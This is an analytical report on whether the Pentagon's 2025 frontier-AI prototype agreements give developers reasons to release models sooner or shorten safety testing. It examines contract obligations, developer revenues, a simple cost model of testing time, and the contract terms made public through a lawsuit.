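# Do defense contracts push frontier AI developers to release faster?

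## The 2025 awards and how to tell whether they speed up releases

In June and July 2025 the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed agreements with four frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each agreement lets the department spend up to $200 million on trial versions of AI tools for military and office work from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Critics think the department is rewarding speed over testing. If they are right, a contract could lead a developer to release a model sooner or test it less. Others think the contracts are too small to matter beside the developers' commercial sales and their race with one another.

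### What the Pentagon bought

All four awards came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which supports AI projects across the armed services. OpenAI received the first. *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025), one of the Pentagon's daily lists of new contracts, describes the job as developing "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and for "enterprise" work, meaning the department's own administration. On 14 July, CDAO (2025) announced awards of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI, and said all four were meant to "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas".

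An agent is an AI system that carries out a workflow, or routine sequence of tasks, using tools and with little human input between steps. Breaking Defense, in *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, explained that a chatbot can suggest hotels for a vacation, while an agent can book them on the traveler's credit card. CDAO did not specify what its own agents would do. OpenAI (2025) gave slightly more detail, mentioning health care for service members, data on military programs and purchases, and cyber defense.

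CDAO wanted to adapt what the companies already sold, an approach it called "commercial-first", instead of paying someone to build a military model from scratch. Because the Pentagon uses versions of the same models as the public, its pressure for faster delivery might also speed up public releases, whereas pressure over a purpose-built military model would affect only that model.

Accounts differ on how long the agreements last. Pentagon officials estimated that OpenAI would finish its work in July 2026, thirteen months after signing. Anthropic, however, said its own agreement was for two years, and *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) gives that term for all four agreements. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026), published after a lawsuit forced the Pentagon to hand over contract papers,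 also gives OpenAI's term as two years. Two years is the better-supported figure, and under it the agreements would run into the summer of 2027. The July 2026 date may mark the end of a first stage.

### Prototype agreements, ceilings and obligations

In legal terms the awards are "prototype other transaction agreements", or prototype agreements for short. These are flexible contracts that the Pentagon may sign outside most of the ordinary procurement rules, in order to develop and try out new technology. (The trade site DefenseScoop at first described the four awards as "indefinite-delivery" contracts, an ordinary type under which an agency places orders as it goes. The official notice of OpenAI's award and Anthropic's statement both contradict that.)

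A prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition. The Pentagon's list for 16 June 2025 has both OpenAI's award and a Navy contract worth up to $96 million for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to work on shipboard wireless networks. The Navy awarded that contract with no rival bidders, under an exception for companies that have already done a prototype project. So a developer that impresses the Pentagon may hope for a larger contract that nobody else can bid on, which is an incentive on top of the $200 million.

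The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the government may pay under the agreement. The obligation, which is the amount the government has legally committed to pay, can be far smaller. On the day of OpenAI's award, it was just under $2 million. The rest depends on options that the Pentagon can decline to exercise. A developer therefore can't count on the full $200 million, and the Pentagon can withhold the unspent balance if the developer disappoints it.

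### From training to military use

A model goes through five steps before a soldier or a Pentagon clerk can use it, and a defense customer could press the developer to speed up any of them.

1. The developer trains the model. A customer can influence this step by explaining which abilities it wants. Under a provision in all four agreements, as The Intercept reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Pentagon may brief the developers on its missions and on threats "to inform development / release of technologies".
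2. The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators, tests what the model can do and how it might cause harm. This is pre-deployment testing. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before release. Pressure here would mean fewer tests, or less time for them.
3. The developer makes the model available to ordinary customers. This is the public release. With it the developer publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the risks it knows about. Pressure would bring the date forward.
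4. The developer or a cloud company installs the model on a network that meets government security rules, and officials grant an authorization to operate, the formal security approval. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, described one of the standards, Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.
5. Pentagon staff start to use the model. This is military deployment.

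Some models skip the third step. Anthropic had built its Claude Gov models for national security customers before the 2025 award, and OpenAI offers government buyers custom models on a limited basis.

Government can also slow a release down. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reported that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let federal officials examine their models. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, described an executive order of 2 June 2026 that asks developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for independent review before public release. An extra check before release could well lengthen the second step, even though the same government is asking for speed.

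The last two steps can come long after the third. OpenAI won its award in June 2025, but ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil, the portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial models, until 31 August 2026. Delays like that are evidence about the Pentagon as a buyer, but very little evidence about how quickly a developer releases its models. The two are easy to confuse because Pentagon officials constantly talk about speed and nearly always mean the Pentagon's own.

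Speed pressure could lead a developer to release a model earlier, add agent features sooner, or do shorter and weaker testing. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a developer might keep its launch date but cut the testing, or add an agent feature early and still test it thoroughly.

### Key dates

- 16 June 2025: CDAO awards OpenAI the first of the four prototype agreements.
- 14 July 2025: CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI.
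- December 2025: The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first model.
- 9 January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders CDAO to arrange for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release.
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI signs an agreement covering classified networks, after Anthropic refuses terms that would allow its models in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.
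- March 2026: Hegseth designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and bans its services from government use.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to government security reviews of their models.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the order on voluntary review before public release.
- 31 August 2026: The Pentagon adds ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil.
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court upholds Anthropic's designation, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), a month after a district judge ruled against it in a separate case.

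### Two views of the contracts

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* (August 2025) that proper testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon took to make the four awards. The Pentagon had also just halved its office for operational testing. Khlaaf saw "signalling for much faster AI adoption without the rigorous processes" that the military has used since the 1980s. Her criticism is about what the Pentagon accepts. It plausibly extends to developers, though she did not spell this out, because a seller has less reason to test thoroughly when a major buyer does not ask for it.

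The best support for this view comes from the Pentagon's own language. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.) Hegseth was addressing Pentagon officials, but suppliers can read the strategy too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned defense suppliers that any company racing toward generative AI more slowly than the department is "already behind" (CNAS, 2026). A commentary on the Anthropic dispute in the legal and policy journal Just Security warned that if other developers profit from Anthropic's refusal, powerful customers will learn that "safety constraints are negotiable". Those constraints were limits on how the military may use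 a model, so the lesson may or may not apply to testing before release.

People inside the industry have mostly played the contracts down. When someone asked on X what OpenAI's February 2026 classified deal was worth, the answer was "a few million $, completely inconsequential compared to our $20B+ in revenue". Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces it among replies from the company's head of national security partnerships. Fortune (2026) reported on 28 February that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told CBS the effect of the supply chain designation would be "fairly small". A week later Fortune (2026) quoted an investor in Anthropic who dismissed the Pentagon deal as "really just one contract", worth roughly 1 percent of annual revenue. These speakers had reasons to sound calm, since OpenAI was defending an unpopular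 deal and Amodei had customers to reassure.

Sources with less at stake reach a similar conclusion. Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), pointed to intensifying pressure "among AI labs and between nations", especially the United States and China. In January 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, promised that the department "will match the velocity of America's AI industry", in a statement that ExecutiveGov carried. His wording suggests that the department is trying to keep up with the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, complained that the department was "stuck in experimentation mode" in its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it pushes its suppliers to move faster.

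Still, a contract can matter more than its share of revenue suggests. A defense deal can open the way to other government work and reassure commercial clients, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Federal Times, 2026). xAI announced its award together with a place on the federal purchasing schedule, which lets every agency buy its products (Mathews, 2025, Fortune). If developers compete for the Pentagon's favor as well as for ordinary customers, then competing for contracts is part of the race. The disagreement is over whether having a defense customer makes developers release faster than they would anyway.

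### What evidence could settle it

A model's release date alone cannot show whether a defense contract sped up its release, because nobody can observe the date the developer would have chosen without the contract. If a developer plans eight weeks of testing but releases after five, the cause could be a rival's launch in week four, a demonstration the Pentagon expected in week six, or extra computers that finished the tests early. An unchanged release date doesn't show that testing was unaffected, either. If training overruns by three weeks and the developer keeps its launch date, testing is three weeks shorter.

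The 2025 awards are also hard to use for comparison. CDAO announced all four within a month, so there was no period when, for example, Google had an award and Anthropic did not. It also chose companies already at the front of the field, so any link between contracts and fast releases may exist because fast developers win contracts. Defense work also began before these awards. Anthropic says its earliest federal deployments came more than a year before, and by July 2025 its Claude models were already running on classified networks through the software company Palantir. Comparing release schedules before and after that month would miss any effect of the earlier work.

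Better evidence would connect a particular decision to the Pentagon. For an earlier release, that could be a contract milestone, internal message or staff account showing that managers moved up a launch to suit the Pentagon. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of documents that might contain such evidence, but the government redacted much of the text. The mention of briefings "to inform development / release" shows that the parties expected to discuss development and release, but it sets no date.

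If military demand sped up the release of agent features, some should have appeared in a government product first, or commercial launches should have followed requests in the contracts. One official's complaint suggests otherwise. In September 2026, the official said that twenty minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems, and that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other staff may have had more access, since the portal's task force had been teaching sailors to build agents that July.

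Reduced testing leaves more evidence than the other two effects. System cards, outside evaluators' reports and revisions to safety frameworks can show whether a developer ran fewer tests or gave evaluators less time. If testing shrank as much at developers with no Pentagon business, rivalry explains the change better than defense money does.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the February 2026 deal "definitely rushed", but he was talking about signing the contract, and said the company wanted to calm the quarrel between the Pentagon and the industry. Nothing in his remark suggests that a model came out sooner.

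Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon business in March 2026 provides the most useful test. If Pentagon contracts speed up releases, Anthropic should have slowed down afterwards relative to OpenAI, Google and xAI, or tested its models for longer. If competition drives release timing, its pace and testing should have changed little. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic challenged the designation in court and may still have wanted to impress the Pentagon to win back its business.

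## What the contracts pay and what a delay costs

Money is the most direct way for a contract to speed up a release. If a developer loses income for each day it holds a model back, it has a reason to test for fewer days. Going by public figures, the Pentagon pays far too little to have much of this effect. The larger contracts a developer might hope to win later are harder to value, but they are a more plausible source of pressure to release faster.

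### Money committed so far

The Pentagon numbered each agreement, so anyone can follow the four through public contract data. OpenAI's number is in the June 2025 notice from the Department of Defense. The other three are in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which lists Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase LLC, but not xAI. All three entries have the same value and description of the work. CDAO named its four suppliers that day as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI already had its agreement, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the company through which xAI signed.

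| Agreement number | Company in the notice | Developer | Obligated at signing | Latest public total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ0883-25-9-0012 | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | OpenAI | $1,999,998 | $1,999,999 (March 2026) |
| HQ0883-25-9-0013 | Google Public Sector LLC | Google | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |
| HQ0883-25-9-0014 | Anthropic PBC | Anthropic | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |
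| HQ0883-25-9-0015 | AIQ Phase LLC | xAI | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |

At signing the Pentagon had therefore committed just under $8 million in all, 1 percent of the combined ceiling of $800 million.

The most recent total is in *HQ08832590012*, the entry for OpenAI's agreement on HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract data. By 31 March 2026 the total had risen by one dollar, probably as a formality when the end date was extended from 15 June 2026 to 15 June 2027. HigherGov's entries for Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*) date from August 2025, so they are too old to show whether those companies received more.

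OpenAI's total is a little puzzling. The Intercept found that later versions of the contracts added new items for the companies to deliver, and that the government redacted the descriptions. Yet the federal entry puts the potential value of OpenAI's agreement at $1,999,999, and the $200 million appears there only in a reprint of the Pentagon's original announcement. The Pentagon may pay for the added work under another agreement, or the public data may leave it out, so it is safest to treat the $2 million as a minimum. The "few million" dollars that OpenAI's side gave as the value of the classified deal of February 2026 would not change the picture much.

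Nine months into the contract, the Pentagon had added one dollar in funding, a slower start than the first reports implied. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted the award with the Pentagon's usual big technology contracts, which have huge headline values, run for years and guarantee only a small part of the money. OpenAI's contract had a completion date of July 2026, which suggested that the company might earn the full sum in about a year.

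In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, also gave OpenAI a one-year, $3.5 million agreement for training on an AI platform. HigherGov lists the full amount as obligated, which is more than the money committed under OpenAI's better-known defense contract.

### The developers' revenue

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Anthropic's was $17 billion (Deutscher, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had $7.56 billion in revenue from its AI business (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). Dividing each sum by the quarter's 92 days gives daily revenue, which can be compared with the Pentagon's contract ceiling.

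| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue per day | Time to take in $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $109 million | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $185 million | 1.1 days |
| SpaceX's AI business | $7.56 billion | $82 million | 2.4 days |

The $2 million that the Pentagon actually committed to OpenAI is less than half an hour of the company's revenue.

Much of the SpaceX figure has nothing to do with Grok. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, listed leases of computing power and the purchase of the coding company Cursor among the sources of growth. Google is even harder to compare, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and sells Gemini as part of many other products. A $200 million ceiling therefore matters even less to Alphabet as a whole.

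The Pentagon award has also been shrinking relative to OpenAI's revenue. When OpenAI won it in June 2025, its ceiling equaled 2 percent of the $10 billion a year that the company claimed to earn. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The same ceiling is now 0.4 percent of annualized revenue, or 0.2 percent if the Pentagon spreads the money over two years.

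Developers have strong financial reasons to hurry, but these come mostly from outside defense contracts. OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. For a quarter of about $10 billion, that shortfall is more than $2 billion, or ten times the Pentagon's ceiling. Anthropic has promised its suppliers even larger sums. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, or nearly $300 million a day, about a thousand times what the full Pentagon ceiling would pay per day.

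Anthropic is in no danger of running out of money, though. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of its public share offering filing, put the company's cash at $131 billion.

### One-dollar and free licenses

While the Pentagon was promising the developers up to $200 million each, the developers were selling their products to the rest of the government for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced on 6 August 2025 that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA 2025). Two weeks later it announced a deal with Google (GSA 2025). *Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov*, a guide from the software reseller Carahsoft, lists the price as $0.47 per agency for a year. In September xAI asked for $0.42, which GSA advertised as its lowest price to date (GSA 2025).

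Prices like these bring in no income, but the developers were apparently still undercutting one another. They gained access to officials, who may ask for a product they use every day when their agency has money to spend.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it cut its license fee for federal, state, local and tribal governments from $15 per user per month to zero and halved the price of usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). The offer lasts 27 months, until the end of 2028, with no minimum purchase. More than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. At the normal fee, a million licenses over 27 months would cost $405 million, twice the Pentagon's ceiling. OpenAI is giving up less than that, because many agencies would never have paid full price and it will still charge for usage. It also promised $1 billion worldwide in subsidized access, training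 and support for people who defend computer networks.

A company willing to give away so much seems unlikely to cut its safety testing for $2 million. It might do so to keep its place with a customer it values this highly, but then the pressure would come from the relationship, almost regardless of the contract's size.

### A simple model of testing time

How much would a given loss shorten testing? A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose a developer has a finished model and must decide how many days, t, to test it before release. Testing longer reduces the expected harm from releasing the model, but each day of delay costs money. The developer picks the t that makes the total cost as small as possible:

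total cost = H·e^(−kt) + c·t

H is the harm the developer would expect, in dollars, if it released the model with no testing. Testing removes harm at a rate k, so k = 0.05 means each day of testing removes about 5 percent of the remaining harm. The cost of one day's delay is c.

One more day of testing is worth its cost as long as it prevents more harm than c. The harm that testing prevents per day is kH·e^(−kt), which falls as testing goes on. The best time to stop is when it has fallen to exactly c, and solving for t gives:

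t* = (1/k)·ln(kH/c)

Now suppose a defense contract adds a further loss of d for each day of delay. The daily cost becomes c + d, and the best testing time falls by:

(1/k)·ln(1 + d/c)

H, the hardest quantity to estimate, cancels out. The formula holds as long as H is large enough that the developer would still do some testing with the contract in place.

The inputs in this example are made up but plausible. Suppose k = 0.05 per day, so that the remaining harm halves every two weeks, c = $50 million a day, and the developer puts H at $10 billion. The developer will then test for 46 days. The full ceiling of $200 million, spread over the 730 days of a two-year agreement, comes to about $274,000 a day. Adding that to the cost of delay shortens testing by 0.11 day, or under three hours. The loss would have to be much larger to matter. At d = $10 million a day, testing shortens by about 3.6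 days, to a little over 42.

The result is sensitive to k, the rate at which testing removes the remaining harm. If k is only 1 percent per day, the same $274,000 shortens testing by about 13 hours.

### Putting in current revenue

The $50 million value for c was only a guess. OpenAI's full revenue of $109 million a day would be too high, because most of it keeps coming in while a new model is in testing, as existing customers go on paying for the old one. The value should include only revenue lost because of the delay, such as sales to customers who would have upgraded or who leave for a rival's newer model. Outsiders don't know how large that share is, so the table below tries three values for OpenAI, with k still at 0.05.

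| Share of revenue lost during a delay | Cost of a day's delay | Cut in testing if the Pentagon pays the full ceiling | Cut in testing from the $2 million obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $109 million | 1.2 hours | 44 seconds |
| 10 percent | $10.9 million | 12 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 percent | $1.09 million | 4.5 days | 1.2 hours |

The Pentagon's money matters more when a delay costs little in ordinary sales, so a developer with modest sales, or one whose customers wouldn't notice a delay, has the most reason to adjust its schedule for a defense customer. The 1 percent row in the table is probably too low for a company in a close race.

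Of the four, xAI comes closest to that description. SpaceX's income from leasing computers does not depend on when the next Grok comes out. If models bring in a tenth of its AI revenue and a delay would lose a tenth of that, c would be about $0.8 million a day, and the full ceiling would shorten testing by nearly six days. Those shares are guesses, and SpaceX's filing does not list its customers' industries, so outsiders can't tell how much of the revenue comes from defense.

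The model also assumes that the Pentagon's money arrives evenly, day by day, so it doesn't cover a payment that depends on meeting a deadline. Releasing x days earlier than the best date raises the developer's total cost by (c/k)·(e^(kx) − 1 − kx), which is very small when x is small, because the last few days of testing are worth only slightly more than they cost. With the original inputs, including c at $50 million, the developer would release up to 11 days early if the whole $200 million depended on meeting a single date. Even for a $2 million payment, it would release a little over a day early.

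The best reason not to dismiss the contracts as too small is that their dates can affect launch timing more than their ceilings do. A modest sum can move a launch by days if the developer would lose it by missing a date, whereas the same sum paid evenly over two years moves it by minutes or hours.

### Larger prizes later

But the developers may really be competing for the contracts that could follow the prototypes. When OpenAI won its award, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project "is structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". The rules for prototypes allow such an agreement without a new competition.

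Contract ceilings can grow quickly. Scale AI, a data company that Meta backs, received a Pentagon deal worth $100 million in September 2025. Eight months later the Pentagon raised it to $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The head of Scale AI's government business said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first contract. If OpenAI's ceiling grew in the same proportion, to $1 billion over two years, the Pentagon would pay about $1.4 million a day. With 10 percent of revenue at stake, that would shorten testing by about 2.4 days. That's a real effect, but it assumes that the Pentagon spends the full ceiling and that each day of delay loses a full day's payment.

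A delay usually costs less than that, because a developer that releases a week late can still win the follow-on contract. The loss from one day's delay is the value of the contract multiplied by the drop in the chance of winning it. If a contract is worth $10 billion and each day of delay lowers the chance of winning it by a tenth of a percentage point, the loss is $10 million a day, the same loss that shortened testing by 3.6 days in the earlier example. If c were $10.9 million instead of $50 million, testing would be 13 days shorter. So a large enough contract could have a serious effect on testing, but only if the developer believed that a few days would affect the Pentagon's choice.

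The Pentagon's budget is close to a trillion dollars, but AI contracts have been a very small part of federal spending. Brookings, a Washington think tank that counts these contracts, found that the government had obligated $261 million under the AI contracts that all its agencies signed between October 2016 and January 2022. That is only slightly more than one developer's ceiling. The number of contracts has since grown fast, from 489 between January 2022 and September 2023 to 1,743 between then and March 2026, though the later period is also longer.

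The government may never pay much of the promised money. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, most of the potential value of federal AI contracts is in contract types whose total depends on later orders or the supplier's costs. The four prototype agreements are an extreme case of this.

More suppliers are also sharing the market. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed AI deals with seven companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that more than 1.3 million staff had adopted GenAI.mil. If every one of them had a ChatGPT license at the old price of $15 a month, OpenAI would earn about $234 million a year, or roughly two days of its current revenue. Agents could push the bill far higher, because they work through many more steps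 than a person typing questions. So the case for a large defense market depends mainly on agents and military versions of the models, and much less on chatbots for office staff.

The last possible benefit is reputation. Even a slight gain in trust among commercial clients would be worth more than the contract. If the award raised OpenAI's sales by 1 percent, it would bring in $500 million a year, five times what the Pentagon would pay annually at the full ceiling. But this benefit comes from having the contract, so releasing a week later would threaten it only if the delay put the contract at risk.

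Anthropic's experience suggests that corporate buyers don't care very much whether a developer keeps its Pentagon work. The Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by June 2026, according to a department statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Amodei (2026) had already said that the supply chain label did not affect the vast majority of customers. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, but its annualized revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October, roughly a fifth above its average pace in that quarter. The company warned in a filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026). Even so, Anthropic earned more in the quarter after losing most of its Pentagon work than OpenAI did with its contracts intact.

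## What the agreements require and when

Even a small contract could change a launch date if it required the developer to deliver a new model by a fixed date. The text of the four agreements stayed almost entirely secret until September 2026, when The Intercept published passages from the contract papers. In them, the companies promise briefings, exercises, training, prototypes and access to their best language models. None of the passages sets a public release date or limits how long or how thoroughly a developer may test a model first. But the government redacted the descriptions of work that it added later, which could include a delivery date.

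### Where the text comes from

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. A legal group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, helped with the lawsuit and has posted the documents on its website. They include the original agreements with all four developers and later amendments. Only one document, OpenAI's, covers work on classified networks.

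The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality as its reasons for redacting the added work. A company would want to keep a launch schedule confidential, so not finding one in the visible text is weaker evidence that the contract lacks one than it would be if the full text were visible.

There is also some doubt about the visible text. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that amendment P00003 to OpenAI's agreement was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days after that said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. OpenAI calls it an early draft. The dispute is over a phrase about models with "minimal refusal rates", but uncertainty about the version makes the rest of the document less reliable too.

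In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained of the same secrecy in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), writing that the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies for classified systems while giving "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics". (Early reports counted seven companies, leaving out Oracle.) In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the wider trend "regulation by contract". She means that the Pentagon and its suppliers increasingly set the rules for military AI in their contracts, instead of Congress setting them in law. If she is right, redacting a contract hides some of those rules as well as the terms of a sale.

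### Seven kinds of work

CDAO presented the awards as a way to "accelerate" the department's "adoption of advanced AI capabilities". The work itself falls into roughly seven tasks.

1. **Scoping uses.** The company helps officials find the places where AI would do the most good. According to the British trade site Calibre Defence, Anthropic agreed to work directly with the Pentagon on this.
2. **Policy exercises.** Engineers and policy experts from all four companies run tabletop exercises with Pentagon staff, who talk through a simulated situation and decide what they would do.
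3. **Risk forecasting.** The company predicts the dangers that its own coming models might pose and takes part in "threat ideation exercises", sessions for thinking up possible threats.
4. **Information sharing.** The company gives the Pentagon access to its best models, briefs officials on how well they perform, and comments on the department's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. The Pentagon may share test data, briefings and plans in return.
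5. **Support.** The company trains military staff and gives presentations at technical meetings. One document has Google leading several seminars on "responsible AI".
6. **Prototyping.** The company builds working tools for military or office use. Anthropic's were to include models fine-tuned on Pentagon data, meaning that they get extra training on specialized material.
7. **Testing models for national security.** One task in OpenAI's amended agreement has the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept reported this task only for OpenAI.

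A company can do most of this work whether or not its next model is ready. It can run a tabletop exercise or teach a seminar in any month, and a late launch would have little effect on either. Risk forecasting is useful only before a launch, so a delay would just give the forecasters more time.

Prototyping and testing do require a model, but it can be an existing one. When Anthropic announced its award, it said it would draw on its existing Claude Gov models and Claude for Enterprise. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* promised a custom version of ChatGPT, which the public had been using for years. A prototype would create pressure to release a model sooner only if it needed an ability that no released model had.

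The duty to provide access to the companies' best models is harder to interpret. If "best" includes models still in testing, a developer could meet the duty by giving the Pentagon a model it hasn't released to the public. If it covers only models already on sale, each launch would trigger the duty, but the developer would still choose the launch date. Even so, an official who knows that a better model exists may ask for it, and the developer may find it awkward to refuse.

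### How the money and the deadlines work

The Pentagon's notices, as reprinted by HigherGov, describe the awards as "fixed amount" agreements. The two sides agree on a price in advance, and it does not rise if the work costs more than expected. Companies are usually paid for completing agreed pieces of work, called milestones, rather than for their hours. A company that finishes early is paid early and keeps whatever it did not spend. This rewards speed only in finishing the contract work.

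Suppose the Pentagon had divided its initial $2 million for OpenAI into 24 monthly milestones of about $83,000 each. In the worst case, one milestone would require the public release of a new AI model. Using the original inputs to the model of testing time, the developer would then release about six hours early to avoid losing the payment. If the Pentagon divided the full $200 million the same way, each milestone would pay $8.3 million, and the developer would release about two and a half days early.

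So a monthly payment alone could do little to speed up a release. Missing a milestone might also endanger the larger contracts that could follow, but milestones for reports, meetings and trials would not affect the launch date.

The agreements' end dates don't create much urgency either. OpenAI's agreement ends in June 2027, and Anthropic's ends in July 2027, according to HigherGov. Developers normally release several models in two years, so a 2027 end date gives them no particular reason to rush any one of them.

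The chance of a production contract is a stronger incentive. Under federal law, the Pentagon can award one without a new competition only if it originally chose the company competitively and the company completed the prototype successfully. Federal records list OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards as competed, though they don't give the number of bidders. The developers therefore still have to complete their prototypes successfully.

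None of the published passages defines success. A developer can use a model it released months ago to build a logistics tool that the Pentagon judges by staff time saved. But if the Pentagon wants an agent that can finish a week of planning work unaided, the developer may need its next model, and then the contract gives it a reason to get that model ready sooner. It might still deliver the model to the Pentagon alone, well before or after the public launch.

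### What the Pentagon tells the developers

The clause in the information-sharing provision on briefings "to inform development / release of technologies" comes closest to linking the Pentagon with launch plans. The Intercept says the companies "could" receive these briefings. Attending them would not oblige a developer to change its schedule.

The clause is also unclear about whether "release" means a public launch or the delivery of a tool to a military unit. A briefing could speed up or delay a launch. For example, a developer has a reason to hurry if an officer describes analysts falling behind on intelligence reports, and a reason to wait if an officer describes how a foreign military would use a new hacking ability.

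The same provision lets the Pentagon share its "plans and strategies for future AI adoption", which may matter more than the briefings on threats. For example, a developer might learn in the spring that the Pentagon will choose an agent for its supply staff in October. If the developer's next model is much better at that kind of work but is due in November, managers would have a commercial reason to launch it a month early. No clause in the contract would show this, so the evidence would be in the developer's internal messages.

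The Pentagon may also supply benchmark datasets, which are test problems drawn from its own work. Developers could test their models on these problems or, with the Pentagon's permission, train on them. This would probably affect what a model does well more than when it is released.

The companies also promised to brief the Pentagon on "current or likely future frontier AI applications" and on how they expect the technology to mature. Once a developer has told a customer what is coming, the customer may plan around it, and a delay becomes embarrassing. Developers presumably give similar previews to their largest commercial customers, who account for far more revenue. The Pentagon would add to the pressure to release on time, but it is unlikely to be the main source.

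All four agreements also refer to future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This means a company builds something, lets people try it, fixes what went wrong and repeats. Frequent updates could reduce the testing each one gets, especially if the company considers an update too minor to need a full set of safety tests. But trials with real users also reveal faults, which a company can fix before anyone relies on the model.

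What the company learns from the Pentagon would reach the public only if the company puts it into its main model, in which case military requests would compete with everyone else's for the engineers' time. If it adjusts a separate version for the Pentagon, ordinary customers would see no difference. The passage describes what the Pentagon hopes the exchange will make possible, but gives no number of rounds and no dates.

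Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the engineers are "working in lockstep" with the department. The published passages support the claim of a close relationship. But her concern was with surveillance, targeting and killing, and engineers can cooperate closely with the department on what a tool should do and still launch it slowly.

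### Warnings about coming models

The risk-forecasting task could slow releases. The contracts call for the companies to help the Pentagon understand the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features", so that it can avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce those risks. To do this properly, a developer has to think about what could go wrong with a model before it launches and describe the dangers to a powerful customer. A manager who had warned the Pentagon in March that the next model might help with cyberattacks would find it harder to launch that model in April with no safeguards against them.

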